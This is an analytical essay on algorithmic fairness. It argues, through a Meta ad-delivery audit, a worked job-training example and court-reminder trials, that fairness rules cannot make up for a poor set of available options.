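*Heterogeneous Earnings Effects of the Job Corps by Gender Earnings* (2019) estimates that existing inequality in earnings, a cause outside the programme, possibly accounts for 82% of the gender difference. The two percentages come from different ways of dividing the gap, so they cannot be added together. If employers pay women less whatever their training, women's ceiling will remain lower even with an ideal list of courses. Judging Job Corps by the comparison with men would then mean blaming it for a problem in the labour market.

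### Ads for for-profit colleges

The opportunity to attend a for-profit college may itself be a bad one. Imana and colleagues cite research in which students at these colleges defaulted on loans more often, earned less and were less often employed than comparable students elsewhere. In 2022, 25% of students at for-profit colleges were Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. The audit tested whether Meta's system would reproduce this racial difference when an advertiser did not ask for it.

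The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also admitted many of their applicants and offered online degrees. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are. The ads in each pair had the same headline apart from the college's name and showed a campus or logo rather than people. They ran at the same time for 24 hours, with the same audience and a budget of $50 each.

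Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their location. Imana and colleagues therefore used public voter records from North Carolina, which include race, to build audiences of 15,000 Black people from one set of regions and 15,000 White people from another. They could then tell a viewer's race from where the ad was seen. They repeated each test with the regions swapped, in case location affected the result.

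For each pair, the researchers subtracted the Black share of the public college ad's viewers from the Black share of the for-profit college ad's viewers. Factors such as who happened to be online affect both ads equally, so they cannot explain a difference. The for-profit ad had a larger share of Black viewers in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. When the researchers used realistic ads with students' faces, the difference grew and was significant for all three pairs. In one comparison for the Strayer pair, it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points.

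They also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up a larger share of the audience for all three ads than for the public colleges' ads, and the difference was significant in two cases. For example, 52% of the users who saw DeVry University's ad were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

This is strong evidence of biased allocation, but it does not establish that the colleges are harmful in the sense defined above. The studies of student outcomes compare for-profit colleges with other colleges, whereas the definition compares them with not studying. By that definition, a degree that costs $25,000 in loan repayments is harmful if it raises lifetime earnings by only $10,000, but not if it raises them by $40,000, even if a public college would have been better. The audit also measured who saw the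 ads, not who enrolled.

Meta made a similar objection in 2025, when the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued it over education ads. It argued that the complaint did not say how many Black users in Washington, D.C., had seen such ads, let alone enrolled and done worse as a result. The judge let the case proceed in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), without deciding whether the allegations were true. She found that the alleged harm came from steering the ads by race, not from the ads themselves. A victory on that basis could change who sees the ads, but the colleges could still offer the same degrees.

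### When people choose what is bad for them

People's choices are not always a good guide to their interests, which weakens the argument that the students chose these colleges and the platform merely helped them. It is true that the ads put students in debt only if they respond, and Brody reports that Meta says it shows people the ads most relevant to them.

Predatory inclusion occurs when a marginalised group gains access to something it was long denied, but on terms that undermine the benefit. *Predatory Inclusion and Education Debt* (2017), by the sociologists Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier, examines this process. In *Race for Profit* (2019), the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor describes how US mortgage programmes of the late 1960s and 1970s opened home ownership to poor Black buyers. Many bought dilapidated houses and lost them to foreclosure, while government insurance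 protected the lenders. A fairness measure that counted approved mortgages would have recorded progress despite these losses.

People may accept such offers because they lack information, because they have no better option, or because their wishes have adapted to their circumstances. Jon Elster analysed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that people who live with lasting deprivation may learn to be content with little, so that their satisfaction hides what they lack. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman in India who carried bricks for years and accepted as normal that men moved on to better-paid jobs closed to her.

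If a researcher had asked Jayamma how satisfied she was, the gap between her job and a better one might have seemed small. A test for tailoring that relies on stated preferences can therefore miss groups that have had the worst options for the longest time.

Remedies that rely on preferences have the same weakness. Suppose Maya and Tom are equally qualified, and the platform shows Tom an ad for a public college and Maya one for a for-profit college. Judging by her clicks, Maya values the for-profit ad at 0.6 and the public one at 0.4, so the policy satisfies PIIF. But if the for-profit college would leave her $15,000 worse off than not studying, and the public one $30,000 better off, the policy fails PIIF if we measure benefit in money. Requiring that nobody do worse than under an individually fair policy would not help if the platform still measured benefit by clicks.

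The platform may not know what Maya wants, since it partly infers her tastes from those of similar users. Brody objects to this, citing the 1950 railway segregation case *Henderson v. United States*. The Supreme Court held that a railway cannot justify refusing a passenger service by pointing out that people like him are served on average.

Ignoring preferences is risky too, because the people who decide what is good for a minority may not belong to it. An official might dismiss Maya's choice as adaptation when she actually needs evening classes that the public college doesn't offer. Nussbaum would guarantee everyone certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, and leave people free to decide whether to use them. A decision-maker could similarly use evidence on debt and earnings to screen out harmful outcomes, then use people's preferences to decide among the rest.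 But if the for-profit college fails the screen and no other college has evening classes, Maya will have no suitable college until another one offers them.

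## Can a fairness rule correct a bad outcome space?

When a decision-maker screens out a harmful college, someone like Maya may have no suitable college left. A fairness rule can't add one, because it only restricts how the decision-maker distributes the outcomes in C. This suggests a general argument that no fairness rule can correct a bad outcome space.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

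1. A fairness rule permits some policies over C and forbids others. Whichever permitted policy the decision-maker chooses, each person gets an outcome from C or a lottery over such outcomes.
2. Nobody can get more from a policy than their ceiling, which is the value to them of the best outcome in C.
3. The ceiling is low for members of the minority.

The minority therefore does badly under every policy, so no rule for choosing between policies can make it do well. The premise about ceilings also holds for lotteries, because an average can't exceed the largest number being averaged.

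Suppose a city offers training to 100 unemployed people, all equally qualified. Eighty of them can study full-time, while the other 20 look after small children. The city runs two full-time courses, a long one (A) and a shorter one (B), each with room for everyone. It does not run C*, a part-time course with childcare. The table shows how much each course would raise a person's yearly earnings, in units of $10,000.

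| | A | B | C* (not offered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Parent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The city could send everyone to A. Because all 100 people get the same outcome, this policy satisfies individual fairness, statistical parity, envy-freeness and PIIF. But each parent gains $2,000, while everyone else gains $10,000.

Sending the parents to B would raise their gain to 0.3. Individual fairness and statistical parity forbid this, but envy-freeness and PIIF allow it, since the parents prefer B and the others prefer A. No policy over A and B can give the parents more than that. If the city opened C* and sent them there, they would gain 0.9 each.

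| Policy | Gain of each majority member | Gain of each parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 84 |
| Majority takes A, parents take B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 86 |
| Majority takes A, parents take C* | 1.0 | 0.9 | 98 |

The fairness rule still matters after the city opens C*. As with employer Z at the career fair, individual fairness would forbid sending only the parents there, while PIIF would permit but not require it.

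### Rules that compare treatment

All four rules compare how a policy treats different people or groups, so they would give the same result for sending everyone to A whether or not the city had a suitable course for parents.

An audit based on envy has the same limitation. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking whether users of a recommender system would prefer other users' recommendations to their own. The system's ordinary records don't contain this information, because people respond only to what they see. So the auditor occasionally shows a user what the system would have recommended to somebody else, and measures the response. The method limits how much worse a user's recommendations may become during the test.

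Comparing every user with every other would take too long on a large platform, so Do and colleagues also define a looser standard. It allows a small share of users to be envious and ignores each user's envy of a small share of others. In tests on film and music data, they set both shares at 10%. The auditor had to examine only 41 users and compare each with 75 others, however many people used the service.

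Such an audit can expose a real disadvantage. If a system's model of taste is too simple, it may serve people with unusual preferences poorly, and the swaps will reveal the mistake if the system shows other users what those people would like. But if the city sends everyone to A, swapping a parent's course for somebody else's changes nothing, so the auditor finds no envy even though B is available and better. After the parents move to B, the auditor again finds no envy, although C* would triple their gain.

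Do and colleagues explain that an envy-free system is also close to optimal if its users' recommendations together cover nearly all the policies that could be best for somebody. This condition is demanding, since with just ten items and six situations in which to recommend one, there are already a million such policies. Even a system that met it would be optimal only given the items in its catalogue.

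The looser standard also puts small groups at risk. If only eight of the 100 people were parents, instead of 20, all eight could envy everybody else and the system could still pass, because 92% of users would have no complaint.

### Rules that measure welfare

Statistical parity assumes that a favourable decision is good for whoever gets it. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, drop this assumption. They compare how often members of each group reach an acceptable level of welfare:

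P(W ≥ τ | minority) = P(W ≥ τ | majority).

Here W is the welfare a person can expect under the policy, and τ is the lowest acceptable level. Suppose the city sets τ at 0.5, a gain of $5,000 a year. If everyone takes A, all the majority members reach that level but none of the parents do. Every policy over A and B fails the test, because it gives majority members at least 0.6 and parents at most 0.3.

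This test detects the defect that the other rules miss. Blandin and Kash count it as a virtue of their definition that sometimes no available policy satisfies it. They suggest that in such a case it might be better to consider interventions outside the available set. The definition can also help measure how unfair each existing option is.

However, the answer depends on the threshold τ. The city passes at 0.25 once it moves the parents to B, and at 0.1 by sending everyone to A. An official who wanted to keep the present courses could choose a threshold that made them look fair.

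The choice of welfare measure matters just as much. Blandin and Kash tested four lending algorithms on 1,000 German loan records. Two of them, both support vector machines, did best when judged by accuracy and by approval rates for men and women. When the researchers counted a default as five times as costly as turning away a reliable applicant, the other two, both decision trees, had lower costs and spread the defaults more evenly between men and women. But the researchers assumed that lender and applicant have the same interests. An applicant who repaid a loan therefore got the same score as a high-risk applicant whom the bank refused, regardless of the interest rate, so the measure could not have shown that the loans on offer suited one group badly.

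The paper's second definition can even hide a bad outcome space. Equal opportunity compares only people who are qualified, and Blandin and Kash wanted to stop decision-makers from influencing who counts as qualified. In their example, a defendant will reoffend only if a judge detains him, so under the usual definition, detaining him makes him look unqualified for release. They instead call a person qualified if some available algorithm would produce an acceptable result for both that person and the decision-maker. The defendant then counts as qualified because releasing him would have turned out well.

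But this definition makes a person's qualification depend on C, so it can treat the lack of a suitable course as a lack of qualification in the person. With τ at 0.5, no policy over the city's two courses gives a parent an acceptable result, so none of the 20 parents is qualified. The rule compares only qualified people, so it leaves the parents out. If the city opened C* at an acceptable cost, all 20 would become qualified, and the city would have to serve them as often as it serves the majority.

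### Equality by levelling down

A city required to give everyone the same expected gain could not do it with A and B alone, because each majority member would always get at least 0.6. It could if it were also allowed to give people no course, which is worth 0. It would send the parents to B and give each majority member a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of nothing. Everyone's expected gain would then be 0.3, and the total expected gain would fall from 86 to 30. The parents would be no better off than when the whole majority got A.

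*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) examines this problem, which philosophers call levelling down. Its hypothetical example is a system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among White ones. The hospital can lower the system's threshold for Black patients, which catches more of their cancers but also raises more false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital could close it by reclassifying some high-risk White patients as low-risk. More White patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

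Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory code examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both narrowed the gap between groups partly by giving worse results to the group that had been doing better. This happens because such methods are designed to lose as little accuracy as possible, so they change the decisions based on the least certain predictions. Both groups have such decisions, so the methods raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Researchers usually report only the size of the remaining gap, which doesn't show who gained and who lost.

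In these cases levelling down is often avoidable, because a hospital or bank can raise the worse-off group's rate further if it accepts lower accuracy. The city can't do the same for the parents, because B is the best outcome available to them. Once they have it, the city can achieve equality only by making the majority worse off. Do and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems, where requiring equal utility lowers total utility whenever users differ in the best service they could get.

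A welfare threshold does not prevent this. If the city is allowed to leave people without a course, it can satisfy Blandin and Kash's first definition at τ = 0.5 by giving each majority member only a 49% chance of A. Nobody then reaches the threshold, so both groups' rates are zero.

### When the benefit itself seems unfair

Another approach asks how much a decision would help each person. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, define the benefit of a treatment, Δ, as the chance of a good result with it minus the chance without it, given what the decision-maker knows about the person. Benefit fairness requires that people who would benefit equally have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group:

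P(treated | Δ = δ, women) = P(treated | Δ = δ, men) for every δ.

On its own, this rule can exclude a minority entirely. Suppose the city can afford only 80 places, all on course A. Giving them all to the majority satisfies benefit fairness, because every majority member would gain more from A than any parent would.

Plecko and Bareinboim recognise that the benefit may itself be unfair, and illustrate this with an invented hospital that can operate on half its cancer patients. Each patient has a severity w between 0 and 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by w/3 for men and women alike. The hospital operates on everyone with a severity above 0.5. This satisfies benefit fairness and saves as many lives as possible, but 75% of men get surgery and only 25% of women. Using a causal analysis, they attribute the whole gap to severity, which is lower among the women because regular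 screening lets doctors find their cancers earlier.

If the decision-maker considers that causal path unfair, the method recalculates the benefit as though the path did not exist. The hospital estimates how ill each woman would have been if doctors had found her cancer as late as they find men's. In the example, a woman whose severity is 0.34 would have had a severity of 0.75. She therefore ranks equally with a man whose severity is 0.75, although surgery would add 11 percentage points to her chance of survival and 25 to his. Operating on the top half of each sex in this ranking removes the gap. By the example's equations, surgery then produces about 116 extra survivors per 1,000 patients, compared with 125 before. The paper also offers a compromise that ranks patients by their actual benefit but limits the gap, for instance to 20 points, with 60% of men and 40% of women treated.

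Treating early diagnosis as an injustice to women seems odd, but the method would work the same way for a more plausible injustice. Suppose women benefited less because surgeons had developed the operation mainly on men. The hospital could then judge the benefit unfair, which would be a judgement about an outcome in C. But the recalculation would only send more women to an operation that suits them badly. To raise their benefit, someone would have to improve the operation or develop another.

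### Unequal starting points

A small benefit does not always mean that a person is badly off. In the surgery example, about 43% of women would survive for two years without an operation, compared with 37% of men. Women gain less from surgery partly because they are healthier to begin with. The parents in the city's programme might gain little and also start out poorer, which is arguably worse.

Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, include starting points in the definition of envy. If person i starts with utility bᵢ and receives the bundle of goods Xᵢ, then i does not envy j if

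bᵢ + uᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ bⱼ + uᵢ(Xⱼ).

Their practical example is ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of extra calls each week. It wants different groups of mothers to be equally engaged in the programme after the calls, so it gives priority to those who were less engaged before.

When a fairness rule counts people's starting points, there may be no fair way to hand out all the goods, even if the rule ignores envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's bundle. Boehmer and Kreisel prove this with four identical items and two people. The poorer person starts at 1 and values each item at 3, and the richer person starts at 10 and values each item at 10. If each gets two items, the poorer person has 1 + 6 = 7 but values the richer person's position, less one item, at 10 + 3 = 13. If the poorer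 person gets three items, the richer person has 10 + 10 = 20 but values the poorer person's position, less one item, at 1 + 20 = 21. Every other division also leaves one of them envious.

They therefore propose a weaker condition, which people can always meet by taking turns. Those who start lowest choose first, and others join in once everyone already choosing has caught up with them. This gives the worst-off the best of the available outcomes, but choosing first will not help them much if none of those outcomes is worth much to them.

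Under this definition, the city has an inequality that doesn't count as envy under ordinary envy-freeness. Suppose the parents start with yearly earnings of 1.0 and the others with 2.0. If everyone takes A, a parent ends up with 1.2 and the others with 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2, so the parents are envious. Moving the parents to B raises them to 1.3, which is still far below 2.2.

The city could satisfy the definition by sending the parents to B and giving the majority nothing. Boehmer and Kreisel exclude envy of people who receive nothing, because otherwise no allocation could be fair when starting points are far apart. A majority member would have 2.0 and would value a parent's position at only 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, so nobody would be envious. Their model prevents this waste by requiring that every item go to somebody, but a city can leave places on a course empty. Taking account of starting points shows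 more fully who is badly off, but it doesn't add anything that would help them more.

### Lotteries, refusal, money and priority for the worst-off

Allowing lotteries does not defeat the argument, although Δ(C) contains infinitely many mixtures even when C contains only two outcomes. A parent with an even chance of A or B can expect to gain 0.25, which is less than B gives for certain. Kim and colleagues also consider people who prefer one lottery to another only if it gives them at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility. By that standard, too, B for certain is at least as good for a parent as any mixture of A and B.

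The argument has two exceptions, but both can be handled. First, people may value variety. Kim and colleagues mention that a mixture of ads over a month may be worth more to someone than any single ad shown repeatedly. Second, one person's result may depend on what others receive. Blandin and Kash give the example of electoral districts, where how well a voter is represented depends on who else lives in the district. Similarly, if all 20 parents took B together and shared childcare, B might be worth 0.5 to each of them instead of 0.3. In such cases, we have to calculate a person's ceiling as the most that any available policy, taken as a whole, could give them. The argument then works as before, but a well-chosen distribution can achieve more than we would expect from the list of single outcomes.

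A right to decline helps people avoid harmful outcomes. If the city's only course charged fees that left parents $3,000 a year worse off, letting them refuse it would raise their result from −0.3 to 0. But if "nothing" was not already in C, the right to decline adds it, so the improvement comes from changing the outcome space. The right also doesn't help the parents in the main example, who gain a little from both courses and would lose by refusing. Some people, such as a defendant awaiting a judge's decision, cannot refuse.

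Money is a more serious challenge, because it can compensate people for almost any shortfall in earnings. If each majority member paid 0.14 and each parent received 0.56, everyone would end up with 0.86. The total would stay at 86, far better than the 30 from levelling down. But "course B plus $5,600 a year" is a new outcome that the city could not assign before. The total is also lower than the 98 possible with C*, before subtracting the cost of running C*.

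The usual fairness rules would not require the city to pay, either. Boehmer and Kreisel mention research on subsidies, in which a planner adds money to an allocation to remove envy. When the parents have B and the others have A, nobody is envious, so no subsidy is needed. The case for paying has to rest on a comparison of welfare. Even then, cash is a poor substitute when the missing outcome is a medical treatment or a way to stay out of jail.

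The last proposal, a maximin rule, gives priority to the worst-off by selecting the policy under which the person who gets least gets as much as possible. It would move the parents from A to B, unlike a rule that only permits the move, and it would never take A from the majority just to achieve equality. But the highest minimum that any available policy gives is 0.3.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose something similar, which they call minimum rate constraints. A decision-maker requires every group to reach a minimum rate of favourable decisions, such as 40%, rather than requiring equal rates. In a test on US income data, they raised the rate for women to that for men without lowering the men's, though this reduced accuracy somewhat. An algorithm can always raise a group's rate by labelling more people favourably, but it can't make the favourable label more valuable. If the city demanded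 a minimum gain of 0.5 for each group, no policy using only A and B could comply.

Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a fairness measure has to be solvable with the data at hand, so its users seldom consider changes that the modeller does not control, such as paying for more cancer screening. When a required minimum cannot be reached, the people in charge can at least see that they need to look further. An unmet demand for equality is less informative, because they could satisfy it by taking courses away from the majority.

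### How far the argument reaches

The claim that no fairness notion can fix a bad outcome space is true of any rule that only selects among policies over a fixed set of outcomes C. Such a rule may give people the best outcome C contains for them, but nothing better. This holds whatever the rule takes into account, including preferences, welfare, causes or starting points.

Fairness rules can still help a minority with poor options. Moving the parents from A to B increases their gain by half, and many real groups are further below their ceilings than the parents were. Some fairness notions can also identify the defect in the outcome space, as a welfare threshold does when set at a sensible level. The argument does not cover methods that apply a fairness standard to the choice of C itself.

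A rule about distribution can also push people to change the outcomes, even though it cannot change them itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Benton County, Oregon, which wanted to extend marriage to same-sex couples but was sued to stop it. The county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled whether the state's marriage law was valid. This was levelling down, but it was a temporary tactic to bring marriage to everyone sooner, and the legal scholar Deborah Brake writes that gay and lesbian residents understood it that way.

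The city might respond to similar pressure. If it could not run any courses until parents could gain at least 0.5, it would forgo a total gain of 86, so it would have a strong reason to open C*. But if the part-time course cost more than the city would spend, it might close the whole programme, and the parents would lose even the 0.3 they had.

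## What fairness researchers have said about judging the options themselves

The city in the previous section could help its parents only by opening a part-time course, and no fairness rule assessed whether its existing courses were good enough. Kim and colleagues left that kind of question to future research. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) states it more fully. The paper lists choices people make before they apply any fairness definition, including the system's goal, the population it evaluates and the decision space, which is the paper's name for the outcome space. Most technical research takes all three as given. According to the paper, the definitions in that research may be able to establish that a decision-maker distributes the available actions fairly, but they cannot establish whether any of those actions is acceptable.

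### Release, bail or jail

In the United States, a judge decides what happens to an arrested person while the case is pending. Many courts use algorithms to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date if released. In a simplified version of this decision, Mitchell and colleagues let the judge choose between release, bail and detention. Fairness researchers often consider only release and detention. For a defendant who can't raise the bail money, even the three options lead to only two outcomes, because setting bail also keeps the defendant in jail.

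Mitchell and colleagues name options missing from both lists. The judge could recommend text reminders of court dates, money for transport to court, childcare, drug counselling or help with finding a job. A lender could offer longer loans at lower interest. In some cases, a policy for a whole community might replace decisions about individuals.

Suppose a court handles 100 defendants from each of two groups, and 20 in each group would miss their court date if released without help. In both groups, the court detains 10 of those 20 and 5 of the other 80. Detention rates and error rates match, so statistical parity and equalised odds both hold. But in the first group, 15 of the 20 would miss the date because they forgot it, while in the second group, 15 of the 20 would miss it because they had nobody to look after their children. The fairness statistics don't measure this difference. If the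 court adds only text reminders to its options, the new set of options will suit the first group much better than the second.

Adding options also requires more knowledge about their effects. Mitchell and colleagues observe that prediction-based systems usually estimate what will happen under one decision, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, and assume that the result of the alternative is known. A judge with five options would need to know how each would affect the defendant. Past records can't show the effects of an option that no judge has used, so someone has to try it to find out.

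### Trials of court reminders

Several US courts have tested text reminders in randomised experiments. In New York City, about 40% of people with a summons for a low-level offence, such as disorderly conduct, used to miss their court date, and the court issued a warrant for their arrest. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, randomly assigned 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number to receive either no messages or three texts in the week before the hearing. The texts reduced missed dates by 8 percentage points on average. The most effective version, which warned of arrest and prompted people to plan the trip, reduced them by 9.9 points.

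Emanuel and Ho ran a larger trial in 2018 and 2019, with over 30,000 defendants in a mid-sized metropolitan area. According to J-PAL's *Costs of Failure to Appear for Arraignment*, some received only reminders, and others could also text questions to court staff. Missed first hearings fell by 8.2 percentage points, but there was no statistically significant effect on jail bookings.

A more recent trial did find one. In *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to receive automated reminders or not. Unlike the New York trial, theirs included people charged with felonies. Reminders cut the share who received a warrant at their first court date from 12.1% to 9.7%, and the share who later went to jail because of a missed date from 6.6% to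 5.2%.

Results are more mixed than these three trials suggest. Of the five earlier text-message trials that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, three had no statistically significant effect, and in one of those the people who received texts had slightly more warrants. But Zottola, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Court date reminders reduce court nonappearance*, pooled 12 studies of postcards, calls and texts, with 79,255 people, and found that reminders made people significantly less likely to miss court dates.

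One of the three inconclusive trials took place in Shasta County, in rural northern California. It is especially relevant here because Owens and Sloan (2022), in *Can Text Messages Reduce Incarceration in Rural and Vulnerable Populations?*, analysed housed and unhoused defendants separately. The table compares this trial's results with those of the other trials. The Santa Clara County figures are for warrants, and the rest are for missed court dates.

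| Trial | People | Without texts | With texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 23,243 | 37.9% | 29.9% |
| Mid-sized metropolitan area | 30,870 | 21% | 12.8% |
| Santa Clara County | 5,709 | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Shasta County, housed | 1,096 | 49.5% | 44.2% |
| Shasta County, unhoused | 363 | 86.5% | 87.7% |

These trials test whether "release with a reminder" is a better outcome than "release", and in most places it seems to be. They don't show that judges detain fewer people when reminders are available. The New York defendants, for example, were not facing pretrial detention. In Santa Clara County, a reminder cost about 60 cents per defendant per case. Reminding 1,000 clients with one case each would therefore cost about $600, and about 14 fewer of them would go to jail, a gain that a rule for choosing between release and detention can't produce.

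### New options can favour the majority too

In Shasta County, the court identified people as probably unhoused if they faced charges such as unlawful camping, or if its records listed no fixed address for them. Owens and Sloan found that housed defendants who were sent a text missed about 11% fewer first court dates, though this result was only marginally significant. They found no benefit for unhoused defendants.

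Part of the reason may be that only 35% of the texts to unhoused people arrived, compared with 55% of those to housed people. But Owens and Sloan still found no sign of a benefit after adjusting for failed deliveries. The unhoused sample was so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Still, a court that relied on text reminders would have good evidence that they work for most defendants, but none for those who miss court most often. Sending reminders through the local shelter would not have solved the problem, since only 16 of the 363 unhoused defendants appeared in its records around the time of their court dates.

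The New York trial had a similar gap in reach. Only about 11% of defendants gave a phone number, and those who didn't were somewhat more likely to miss court.

Changing the form of an option may change whom it reaches. Reminder phone calls in New York state reduced missed court dates from about 19% to 12%, according to J-PAL's *Using simple reminders to reduce failures to appear in court*. *Benefits of Live Court Date Reminder Phone Calls During Pretrial Case Processing* reports a reduction of the same size, with people of colour benefiting more than white people. Mailed reminders require an address instead of a phone. In Sacramento County, they reduced missed dates by 8.2 percentage points from a baseline of 51%, according to ideas42's *How mailed reminders boost appearance*, although this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial.

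Alicea-Lozada (2025), in *Increasing appearance rates via reminders*, lists transport, childcare and work among the common reasons for missing a hearing. Reminders do not provide childcare or a ride to court. None of the trials above offered childcare, but Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2022), in *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, tested free transport in Seattle. They gave transit cards to people leaving jail on randomly chosen days. Some cards held $15 and others allowed two to three months of free travel.

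Of the people who received a card, 47% missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42% of those who received none. The $15 cards were a poor test, because half were empty within 22 days and the hearing came 27 days after release on average. The pandemic also stopped the trial at 468 of a planned 4,000 people. The results for the longer passes are compatible with a reduction in missed hearings of as much as 15 percentage points, or with none. So transport money remains a plausible option, but there is little evidence that it works. People did use the passes heavily for other journeys, a benefit that a count of missed hearings leaves out.

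*Removing Barriers to Pretrial Appearance* (Safety and Justice Challenge, 2021) describes how the public defender in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, linked its text reminders to a case manager who could arrange transport and other basic assistance. Hennepin County, Minnesota, offered free rides to court.

A court that offers rides has to decide who gets them, which raises the usual fairness questions. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) simulated a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White defendants, where rides for Black residents cost more because they live farther from the courthouse. With a budget of $10,000, the city could get 730 more people to court if about 30% of the rides went to Black residents, or 710 more if half did. When the researchers asked 144 Americans to make a similar choice, only 19% chose the plan that kept the most people out of jail.

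### Criticism of the institutions behind the list

Text reminders leave the court much as it was. Other critics want larger changes but disagree about where to start. In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Chelsea Barabas and colleagues start with the algorithm's purpose. They argue that courts should use machine learning to help find the causes of crime and ways to reduce them, rather than to predict who will offend. For missed court dates, a prediction might put a defendant's risk at 40%. A causal analysis might find that childcare would lower it to 15%, and the court would then know one way to reduce the risk. Statisticians have established methods for estimating such effects, and the reminder trials are a simple example. But these methods can only measure the effect of an option, such as childcare, once a researcher has thought of it.

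In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe ask who chose the algorithm's objective. They object that common fairness definitions accept any inequality that "merit" seems to justify and cover only treatment within the algorithm. They propose measuring how an algorithm changes inequality across the whole population. They also infer from a decision how much weight the decision-maker must have given each person's welfare, which indicates whose interests had power.

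The result of that second calculation depends on which options we include. Suppose the city from the previous section sends the parents to course B and everyone else to A. If A and B are the only possible courses, this is best for both groups, so we can't infer the city's priorities from it. But suppose the city could have opened the part-time course for an extra $60,000 a year. The course would have raised the 20 parents' earnings by another $6,000 each, or $120,000 in total. By refusing, the city valued a dollar of the parents' earnings at less than 50 cents of its own money. Kasy and Abebe's method could therefore detect neglect in the choice of courses, but only if someone first adds the missing course and its cost to the calculation.

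In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) wants researchers to model the whole organisation that makes a decision, including its staff, budget and appeals process. His example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White ones. Narayanan asks whether the tool would have been just if the two rates had been equal. It would still have helped courts jail people for crimes they had not committed, and people can object to that whatever the racial balance.

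His hiring example concerns the options more directly. Employers use automated video interviews and personality games mainly for jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely for the engineers who build such tools. If a company treats all its shop applicants the same way, an audit of that group may find no disparity. Auditing one system at a time therefore misses the burden on lower-paid workers as a class.

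Narayanan's essay is largely an agenda for future research, but it also cites work that judges an option directly. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. The survey provides a standard for judging detention itself, which a comparison of detention rates can't do. But a survey can't settle what a court should do, and Narayanan acknowledges that other methods could give different results.

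Narayanan also questions treating a budget as fixed and using an algorithm to decide who gets a share. For example, a welfare office might have the budget to help 100 people, of whom 60 are in need. A better prediction model would raise the proportion in need to 70%, but it would cost as much as helping 20 people. The office would then help only 56 people in need out of 80, so it would do better to keep the simpler model. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo that derives conditions under which wider access beats better prediction. Widening access can let a program serve more people, but it doesn't improve what each person receives.

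### Changing what a decision leads to

A loan is a good example of an outcome that somebody could improve. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model a lender that approves everyone whose probability of repayment, π, is above a threshold. An approved borrower who pays on time becomes more likely to repay in future, by an amount k. One who pays late becomes less likely to, by ck, where c measures how severe the penalties are. The average change for a borrower is therefore

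k[π − c(1 − π)].

If k is 0.03 and c is 2, a borrower with π = 0.9 gains 0.03 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.021, and one with π = 0.6 loses 0.006. The loan makes the second borrower's finances worse on average. The lender can prevent this loss by raising the threshold, but then the second borrower gets no loan and stays at 0.6. If lighter penalties reduce c to 1, the first borrower gains 0.024 and the second gains 0.006.

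The gap between the two still grows, by 0.018 instead of 0.027. Zhang and Hosoi prove that, under certain conditions, every choice of threshold either preserves the inequality between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group or amounts to levelling down. They compare changing the threshold with reducing the penalties, either for everybody or only for the disadvantaged group. They take this kind of "structural intervention" from Ben Green, who proposed changing the consequences of an algorithm's prediction. For a defendant with a high risk score, that could mean less time in jail and more social services.

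Policymakers can use this method to compare reforms, but the result depends on how hard they think each reform would be and how much they value equality over efficiency. The method also represents each reform as a change in one number. A borrower whose religion forbids interest needs a different kind of loan, which no value of c can represent.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young made a more general objection decades earlier. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that theories of justice focus on who gets which goods and take for granted the institutions that produce the goods and their distribution. One of her examples is a Massachusetts town whose residents fought a planned hazardous waste plant. They complained that state law gave them no power to refuse it, and distributing waste plants more fairly among towns would not have addressed that complaint.

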